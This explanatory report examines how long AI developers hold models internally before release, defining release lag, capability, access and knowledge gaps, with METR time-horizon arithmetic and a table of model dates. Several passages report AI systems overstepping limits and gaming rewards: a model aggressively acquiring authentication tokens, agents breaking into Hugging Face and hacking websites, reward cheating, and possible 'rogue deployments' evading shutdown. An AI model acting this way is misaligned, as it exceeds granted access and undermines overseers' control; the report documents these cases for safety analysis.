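# The gap between AI developers' internal models and the models they release

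## The stages between training a model and releasing it

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model that its staff used "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself. Anthropic had no plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions of its models that it trains without intending to release them.

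A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their staff can use a new model as soon as it works, but customers have to wait until the company opens access. Until then the model is unreleased, even if outsiders know it exists. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, put the wait at months for each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

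### From pretraining to general release

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous body of text. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but follows instructions poorly, so hardly anyone except the researchers who train it has a use for it. During the run, those researchers compare the model's prediction error with what they projected from smaller runs, which gives them some idea of how strong the model will be before anyone has given it a task.

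Reinforcement learning trains the base model to carry out tasks. The model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a faulty program. An automatic check or a second model scores each attempt, and the training program makes whatever led to high scores more likely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described the method as one of the main sources of recent gains and also as a source of risk, because a more capable model gets better at raising its score by cheating. During this stage the model also runs code and uses tools inside practice settings called environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had paused its higher-risk environments on pre-release models for several weeks. During the pause, the company built an automatic filter to monitor the environments, and designed the filter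 so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

Each kind of training produces more than one model. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, and tries out different data, tasks and lengths of training. Staff can question a checkpoint, test it, use it for work or start new training from it. Outsiders occasionally see one. For example, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, includes an "early" version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in its public list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions, which they train to do whatever the user asks. Testers want these versions because refusals can hide a model's abilities.

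Capability tests measure what a model can do. Safety tests check how it behaves without instructions to behave well, and whether its filters work. Testing takes time even when much of it is automated. For one of its standard measurements, METR connects the model to software that gives it tools, tunes the setup on a small group of tasks, and then runs the model six separate times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks. At this stage, only the developer's own testers and the outside evaluators it has approved have access to the model.

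Internal deployment begins when the developer starts using the model for real work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. It can start with a small pilot. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic on the "internal pilot usage" of Claude Opus 4.6, during which the model aggressively acquired authentication tokens, credentials that give access to other systems.

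Stix and colleagues describe several ways internal use can differ from a sale. The internal model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. Certain employees and other AI systems have privileged access to it, and the company can apply it to the work it values most, AI research. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence on how closely companies examined a model before using it themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which disclosed Model 2, now provides a little evidence in a section on the review before internal deployment.

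By the spring of 2026, developers' internal models were doing substantial work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study found that AI agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The agents did much worse on work that called for strategic judgement.

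Settings meant for internal use can also reach people outside the company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article for The Next Web, reports that one such setting at Anthropic switched off bioweapon filters for outside contractors for eleven months, during which the contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models. Lü (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, puts the number of contractors at about 50,000. The setting had also turned off the logs, so ordinary monitoring did not detect the fault. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

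In a limited release, the developer opens the model to selected partners or testers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. In a risk assessment of 7 April 2026, it said it used the model heavily itself and had made it available to certain customers, but not to the general public. In such a release, the public knows that the model exists and hears what the company and its partners choose to share, but cannot try it.

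General release makes the model available to any customer who accepts the terms. Most frontier developers keep the weights and sell access through their own servers, which lets them withdraw a model later. Others publish the weights, which they cannot take back. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. In February 2026 it also began publishing risk reports, which assess the company's AI systems as a whole. The difference matters for a model that is never released, because there is no release to prompt a system card.

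### When a model is finished

These stages overlap and repeat. A developer can test one checkpoint while reinforcement learning continues on the next, then use the tested checkpoint internally, find a fault and train it further. It can also return to an old base model months later and produce a stronger model with better training tasks. "The end of training" may therefore mean the end of pretraining, the end of the reinforcement learning that preceded the first internal use, or the last adjustment before release, and these dates can be months apart.

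One base model can also yield several products, such as a general assistant and a specialist in code, as well as models that are never sold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew attention to a "Model 1" that is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic did not expect to deploy Model 1 widely, either internally or externally, so it would be odd to count it as a delayed product.

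In distillation, a developer has a large model answer many questions and trains a smaller one to reproduce the answers, or the probabilities behind them. The smaller model keeps much of the larger one's ability and costs far less to run. A company can then sell the small model and keep the large one, so the public uses a model derived from one it cannot access. An unreleased model can also influence a released one by generating its training data. Anthropic listed data generation among the uses of Model 2.

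### Three yardsticks

Any claim that an internal model is "ahead" needs a measure. METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

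p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, since p is one half when t equals H. The figure describes the difficulty of the work and says nothing about how long the model can run unattended. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

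The time horizon leaves out most work outside software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the untidy parts of work within those fields, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can score nearly all of them. METR also warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it used until the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new evaluation of public models. The evaluation added much longer tasks and some that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of the judgement tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

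Two reanalyses affect how to interpret a gap between two time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error of plausible size in the human completion times would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. Claims about unreleased models usually concern a single model's horizon, which is less certain than the trend across many models.

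The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together, so AI models can be compared on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI. Such an index does not measure abilities that its benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to verify, even though it has in programming and mathematics.

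Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, about 2.30. With one in nine the loss would be about 2.20. Developers can read the figure while pretraining is still going on, months before there is a product to test. It misses everything that reinforcement learning adds later, and two losses are comparable only if both models predicted the same text, cut into tokens in the same way.

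### Risks that arise before release

Most safety testing in 2024 focused on public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argued that this approach copied how cars, toys and medical devices are tested, which mainly endanger the buyer. A powerful model can harm people who never use it, even before the company releases it.

A model can be stolen as soon as its weights exist. METR noted that a company can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but that the risk of theft remains for as long as the company holds the weights. AI Frontiers added that thieves have a reason to prefer unreleased models, since whoever steals a model at its release is already months behind. An employee or the company's leadership could also use a very capable model for private ends without anyone outside knowing that it exists. Stix and colleagues described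 a more extreme case, in which a company gathers power undetected until it can disrupt democratic institutions. In early 2025 these risks were hypothetical, and misuse by insiders largely remains so.

There are already documented cases of misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend. Mills reported that unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review.

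METR's study of the four companies concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. That reassurance applies to the models of early 2026, and METR expected it to weaken within months.

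The remaining risk comes from using a model to build its successor. An unreleased model that writes training code or generates training data can pass on a flaw, or a saboteur's tampering, to every later model. Using models this way may also speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the extent of this speedup at one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised the result as showing that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

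## Four gaps that are easily confused

The claim that a developer's internal models are "six months ahead" of the public can mean four things. The newest model may be six months from release. The best internal model may already score as well as the best public model will in six months. Staff may be using something that customers will not get for six months. Or staff may know something that outsiders will not learn for six months. These often go together, but each can be true without the others.

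### The definitions

The **release lag** is the time a model waits:

release lag = date of general release − date of a stated internal milestone

The lag is measured for a single model, in days or months. Anyone quoting it has to say which milestone it starts from, because the end of pretraining and the first internal use can be months apart. For a model that hasn't been released, outsiders can give only a minimum lag, which grows by a day every day. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that a company's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent. An average lag over released models therefore leaves out the models that developers never release.

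The **capability gap** belongs to a date:

capability gap = score of the best internal model − score of the best released model

Both scores have to come from the same measure on the same day. The gap widens when a strong new model finishes training and narrows when a developer releases one. The gap also depends on whose models are compared. A company that trails its rivals can have an internal model well ahead of its own products but behind a model a rival already sells.

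The **access gap** is the difference between what insiders and outsiders can use. It has no single unit because it includes which models each group can run, how much computing power they can use on a question, which tools the model has and which safeguards apply. Access may also differ among outsiders, such as customers, testing organisations and governments.

The **knowledge gap** is the difference between what insiders and outsiders know about a model's abilities. This gap can persist after release. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind, and it does not promise to cover every important model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without an estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were both already on sale. Anthropic had a head start in learning what Opus 4.7 could do because it had used versions of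 the model substantially before release.

A release lag can be long even when there is no capability gap. If a company holds a finished model for a year and meanwhile releases a better one, the old model has a lag of at least a year but adds nothing to the gap. Conversely, if a company trains a much stronger model and releases it three weeks later, the lag is short but the capability gap is large for those three weeks.

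Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 narrowed the knowledge gap but not the access gap, since outsiders still could not use the model. They learned that it was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", in Anthropic's words as quoted by Mowshowitz, and that the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a model of that name 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's table of models.

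According to the programmer Simon Willison's live notes on the announcement, o3 scored 96.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 83.3% for o1, OpenAI's existing reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o3 scored 87.7% and o1 scored 78.0%. Outsiders could therefore calculate a capability gap of about 13 points on the first test and 10 on the second. The access gap was almost complete because customers could not use o3. The knowledge gap was smaller than usual for an unreleased model because OpenAI had published the main results itself.

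The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, also tested the December model. Its report *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gave a score of 75.7% within the computing limit for the public leaderboard, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. When the foundation ran the same benchmark on the April release, o3 scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium, according to *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

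OpenAI confirmed that it had released a different model from the one it showed in December. It had tuned the April model for chat and products and offered it with less computing power per question. It also said that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the December model's training but had not trained the released model directly on those puzzles. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the results do not show how much each one mattered. The "low" setting also meant different things in the two tests. On its high setting, the released model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard because it covered too few puzzles. The 82% is probably too high as well, because the answers that came back first were more often correct.

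So the 117 days are the time between the announcement of one model and the release of a related one. This is a minimum release lag for the product called o3, because OpenAI must have had a working model before it announced the scores. The December model itself has no release lag, since OpenAI did not release it. Epoch AI's table gives o3 a single publication date, in December, but the capability score next to it comes from the April version. Plotting that score at that date would credit OpenAI with the result four months before the model that achieved it came out.

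Part of the access gap remained after the release. Customers could use a model called o3 in April, but they could not run the system that had scored 76% on ARC-AGI in December.

### Secret, specialised and partly shared models

If nobody outside a company knows that a model exists, outsiders who compare only known models will find no capability gap, however large the real one is. They may be able to work out the lag later. For example, Pistillo notes that when OpenAI released GPT-4, it disclosed in the system card that the model had been available internally for six months.

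With specialised models, the size of the capability gap depends on the task. Suppose a developer trains a model on the company's code until it is excellent at finding faults in the company's training programs, but no better than the company's products at anything else. The gap is then large on that task and zero on a general index, and both figures are correct. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so "six months ahead" means little unless the speaker names the task. A general index would miss Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, which is a system for mathematical research. Epoch AI's table of models lists it as unreleased and has no ECI score for it.

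Insiders and customers can also use the same model with different amounts of computing power. When ARC Prize gave the December o3 more computing power, its score rose by about 12 points. The clearest approach is to measure the capability gap by comparing models at equal computing power, and to count any difference in the computing power people can use as part of the access gap. A company that ran its best model with ample computing power for its own researchers, but sold it with a tight limit, would then have a large access gap and no capability gap.

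The same rule applies to safeguards. If staff can use a version that never refuses, they can use more of the model's capabilities than customers can, even though the model is no stronger. Refusals can lower a test score, so testers have to record which version they tested.

If a developer opens a model to partners and a government but not to the public, the release lag continues because general release has not happened. The access gap is small for the partners and complete for everyone else. Definitions differ on whether such a model is still internal. Pistillo cites Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who count a model as internal even if a few outside experts can use it. Meta's definition covers only models available exclusively to its own personnel.

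Sharing a model with a few outsiders may also add little to public knowledge. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026, METR saw evidence that it could not publish. It kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers could learn that evidence was missing but not what it was. Full publication might not have settled the matter either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A government agency with early access could likewise know far more than the public and still be unsure how to interpret what it knew.

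### Rate of progress times lag

Outsiders can find out a lag more easily than an internal score, because release dates are public and developers sometimes disclose the earlier date. To turn a lag into a capability gap, they multiply it by the speed of progress:

capability gap = rate of progress × lag

If an index rises by a roughly steady number of points a month, multiplying that number by the lag in months gives the gap in points. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and has an ECI score of 150.0 in Epoch AI's table. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months later and scores 158.2. That is a rise of about one point a month, so a six-month lag would mean a gap of about six points.

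Time horizons grow by doubling, so here the answer is a multiple:

internal horizon / public horizon = 2^(L/D)

L is the lag and D is the doubling time, both in months. The exponent L/D is the number of doublings during the lag, again a rate (1/D doublings per month) times a lag.

The doubling time has shortened considerably. METR (2026), in an update on its task set, put the trend from 2019 to 2025 at one doubling about every 7 months. At that rate, a six-month lag makes the internal horizon about 1.8 times the public one (2^(6/7)). Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, at which the same lag makes it about 3.2 times the public one (2^(6/3.6)). Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives intermediate estimates of about 185 days for 2024 and about 135 days for 2025 up to August. The table gives the internal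 horizon as a multiple of the public one.

| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 185 days (2024) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 135 days (2025, to August) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |

A developer could therefore keep its lag at exactly six months while the gap grew from 1.8 times to 3.2 times. Cutting the lag to three months over the same period would only keep the gap at 1.8 times. Someone who tracked only release dates would see no change in the first case and an improvement in the second.

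The absolute numbers are now large as well. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. On the same trend, a model six months ahead would have a horizon of about 86 hours, or more than two 40-hour weeks of skilled human work. This figure is only an extrapolation, since nobody has measured such a model.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula shifts the public trend earlier by the lag, L, which implies that the best internal model today has the horizon that the best public model will have in L months. This holds only if the developer releases its best models in order, unchanged, and after the same wait each time. Model 2 doesn't meet these conditions because Anthropic does not plan to release it, and o3 doesn't because OpenAI changed it before release.

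The formula overstates the gap if a developer keeps training a model before releasing it, because the version that existed six months before release was weaker than the one customers eventually get. If the developer sells a smaller, distilled version and keeps the original, the formula understates the gap. The public trend also follows the best models from several companies, so it may not describe any one company well.

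The relevant rate of progress is the one over the coming months, when today's internal models will be released. Past doubling times are a proxy for that rate, and they underestimate it if progress is speeding up. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's summary, so a constant rate is hard to assume.

Measuring both models directly would avoid these assumptions, but single measurements are rough. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with its old task set and 2.3 times with the revised one. Even the smaller margin is wider than the 1.8-fold gap that a six-month lag produced at the older pace, so comparing two models could easily miss a gap of that size. Measurements are especially weak for very long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

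The trend is more certain. ErnestScribbler's variants all changed the 3.6-month doubling time by less than 10%, and a 10% change in either direction would put the six-month multiple between about 2.9 and 3.6. Some errors also cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, but a correction that raised the internal and public horizons by the same proportion would not change their ratio.

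A threefold difference in horizon doesn't necessarily mean a threefold difference in anything else. Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Equal multiples of horizon therefore correspond more closely to equal increases in difficulty for current models, whose horizons are many hours long, than they did for models with horizons of a few minutes.

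### The lag of open-weight models

The gap between open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and closed models is also measured in months, but it has little to do with the other four. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a gap of three months, or about 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as having widened slightly since October 2025.

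The four-month figure compares only released models, so it does not show what models any company has internally. It would be the same if OpenAI and Anthropic released every model on the day they finished it, or if they held every model for a year and the open-weight developers' releases also came a year later.

The size of the gap also depends on whether the analyst measures it in time or in score. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the pseudonymous yaroslavvb (2026), counts the months between an open model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. By that measure, in June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, which it had roughly matched with a score of 51 on a combined index. It was also nine points behind the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

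Epoch AI's two figures, an 8-point gap and a four-month lag, do not match each other exactly either. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but those models came out eight and a half months apart. At that pace, a four-month lag should equal only about four points. One possible reason is that closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to pass a given score often passes it by a wide margin, so a lag measured from its release date is short relative to the gap in points.

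The measured lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the leading open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, and open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

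Someone who can run only open-weight models faces both lags. If the leading closed developer keeps its best model internal for three months before release, and open-weight models trail released closed models by four months, that person is about seven months behind the closed developer's staff. Open-weight developers may be less far behind, because they can have unreleased models too.

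## How long developers have held models before release

Calculating a release lag requires two dates, and developers usually publish only the later one. The table gives the known dates for thirteen models, mostly from the developers' own documents. A blank cell means the date is missing, but the developer may still have gone through that stage. For example, GPT-5's row has only one date, although OpenAI tested the model extensively inside the company before launch, according to AI Frontiers.

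| Model | End of training | First internal use | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | | | 14 March 2023 |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | About September 2022 | 7 February 2023, inside Bing | 14 March 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024 | | | 20 June 2024; upgraded version 22 October 2024 |
| o1 | | | | 12 September 2024, as a preview |
| GPT-5 | | | | 7 August 2025 |
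| Claude Opus 4.6 | | Before release, during late training | | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | Before release | | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | | Before release | | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | | | 9 June 2026, as Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | In testing by 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Between 3 and 8 September 2026 |
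| GPT-6.1 Astra | | | | None; reportedly cancelled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | | | November 2026 |

### The evidence behind the dates

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Pistillo, citing the system card, says the model was available internally for six months before release, which puts the first internal use at about September. Some outsiders used GPT-4 before they knew it existed. On the day of the release, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing search engine, which had opened in preview five weeks earlier, had been running on an early version of the model.

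The only starting date for measuring how long Anthropic held Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a passing remark by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained the model 9 to 12 months earlier, between January and April 2024. Anthropic had released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet by January 2025, and Amodei did not specify which one he meant or whether "training" included the stages after pretraining.

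o1 was the first model that OpenAI sold as a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts ten months of secrecy for o1. He starts from Q*, an OpenAI research project that reached the press in November 2023. Q* shows that the research existed by then, but the model that OpenAI eventually sold may have been much younger. The secrecy was also incomplete, since journalists were already writing about the project.

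Pistillo quotes passages showing that staff used three models from early 2026 before their release, but the passages do not show whether staff had them days or months earlier. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described giving staff several snapshots of the model late in training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". The passage on Opus 4.7 mentions substantial internal use before release, and the one on GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a version that was not yet final.

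Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented start of internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities, so the company for the first time held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. After the review, it released a first early version internally on 24 February. By the time the model was announced on 7 April, staff were using it in research, in training other models and in security work, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

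On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two configurations with the same weights. The *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the version for vetted partners and Fable 5 as the version for everyone, with additional filters.

It is less clear when OpenAI began using GPT-6 Astra internally. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had tested the model over the previous few days and was pausing some of its internal work on it. The table does not treat 7 August as the first internal use, because testing a model is not the same as using it for real work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) described a period of restricted internal deployment, followed by wider availability to staff as a coding agent. Astra's internal use therefore has at least two possible starting dates, and the lag depends on which one is used.

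The length of the hold also depends on whether it ends at limited or general release. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced access for a limited set of organisations that day and for paying customers "over the coming days". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identified the organisations as members of a programme called Daybreak Access. A price guide, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the model in OpenAI's interface for developers on 8 September. General release probably came within five days of limited release.

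### The intervals

The next table turns these dates into intervals. Several start from different milestones, so their lengths are not directly comparable.

| Model | Interval starts with | Interval ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Training, spring 2022 | General release | About 9–12 months |
| GPT-4 | End of training | General release | 195–225 days |
| GPT-4 | First internal use | General release | About 6 months |
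| o1 | Press reports of Q* | Release of the preview | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, by Amodei's remark | Release of the first version | About 2–5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, by Amodei's remark | Release of the upgraded version | About 6–9 months |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use | Limited release | 42 days |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | First internal use of Mythos Preview | General release of Fable 5 | 105 days |
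| GPT-6 Astra | Report of internal testing | Limited release | 27 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Report of internal testing | General release | 27–32 days |

Amodei's one remark about Sonnet is consistent with any lag from two to nine months. For o1, the end date is also uncertain, because OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. Counting only the full model gives an interval of about a year. The 117 days for o3 are counted from its announcement, which comes later in a model's development than the starting points used for the 2022 and 2023 models.

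How long Anthropic held Mythos Preview depends on the starting point. Staff received an early version on 24 February, 42 days before the limited release. Anthropic ran most of its published tests on the final version, so training continued after internal use had begun. The holding period was therefore shorter than 42 days if measured from the end of all training, and longer if measured from the end of pretraining.

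OpenAI finished what it called training for GPT-4 in August 2022. Staff then had the model for about six months, and the company kept adjusting its behaviour until launch. Anthropic gave staff early versions of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview while training was still going on. Starting internal use earlier lengthens a lag counted from first internal use, even if the time between the end of training and release is no longer than it was for earlier models.

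The 105 days to Fable 5 are how long the public waited for a model roughly as strong as Mythos Preview for some kinds of work. They are not a release lag, because Fable 5 is a different model. When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, whereas Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 and modestly above Mythos Preview on developing exploits. The public was therefore still waiting for an equivalent of Mythos Preview in cybersecurity after 9 June. Other filters cover biology, chemistry and some work on building frontier AI models.

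Astra's 27 days are a minimum, since OpenAI must have had a working model before testing began. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If that training contributed to the released version, Astra was still unfinished in July, and OpenAI released it no more than about ten weeks after training ended. Part of the wait was unplanned. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

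A similar argument gives a tentative limit on how long OpenAI held GPT-6.2 Astra before release. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. If that run produced GPT-6.2 Astra, the company released the model within about three months of finishing its training. The run may have produced some other version, in which case the date sets no limit. MacRumors (2026) reported that the related GPT-6.2 Sol reached ChatGPT's Chat tab on 23 November, but the end of a rollout does not show when staff first had a model.

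### Whether lags have grown or shrunk

Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya, in their AI Frontiers commentary of August 2025, described months of internal use as normal. They wrote that companies were increasingly keeping systems well ahead of the public ones for internal use, and expected this to intensify. Their main argument is that a company whose model can do the work of engineers and researchers gains by using it and helps its competitors by selling it. They gave examples of models that the public could not use, but no series of dates from which to calculate a trend.

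Shlegeris, writing after the announcement of Mythos Preview, took nearly the opposite view of the recent past. He accepted that OpenAI had held GPT-4 for about seven months after pretraining and had kept o1 secret for longer. But he thought competition had since pushed companies to release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluations. OpenAI's lead had shrunk, and it probably could no longer keep a leading model to itself for seven months. He argued that staff might hear about some new capabilities before the public did, but usually not long before.

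Some of this disagreement comes from the two sides measuring from different points. Delaney and Acharya count safety testing, evaluation and refinement as part of a model's time inside the company. Shlegeris's claim about quick release covers only the time after evaluations end. A model that spends three months in testing and goes on sale the following week would fit both descriptions.

The two sides also measure different things. Shlegeris's main estimate is of the knowledge gap. He thinks working at an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The estimate covers everything an employee learns that bears on making AI go well, and he considers the methods of safety training more important than early news of capabilities. He compares employees with outsiders who talk to company staff all the time and hear the rumours, so a member of the public, or an official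 without such contacts, would be further behind. Shlegeris said he was not very sure of the figure, although the staff he had asked gave a similar median.

The 2026 dates support Shlegeris's view of the models that companies released. Fable 5 came out 105 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. The finished version of Astra was probably held for weeks before release. None of the 2026 intervals is as long as the seven months that OpenAI held GPT-4 or the nine to twelve months that Anthropic held the first Claude.

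This is thin evidence for a trend, though. The comparison from first internal use relies on one model from each of two companies, and on treating Fable 5 as a substitute for Mythos Preview. The table has end-of-pretraining dates for older models but none for those of 2026, so it cannot show whether the lag from that point has fallen. Astra's minimum of 27 days cannot show a fall either, because the true lag could still be six months. Only the inference from the July training pause puts an upper limit on Astra's lag, and that limit applies to the last stage of training.

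The record is mixed on how early staff learn about capabilities. Shlegeris wrote that Anthropic published evaluation results for Mythos Preview one month after deploying it internally. The actual interval was six weeks, still well under his 2.5 months. Within days of testing Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Detailed scores followed in September. Outsiders therefore learned the main conclusion long before they could use the model. Neither case is typical, because both companies had found a danger that gave them a reason to speak. They might not have announced a model that was merely better at research.

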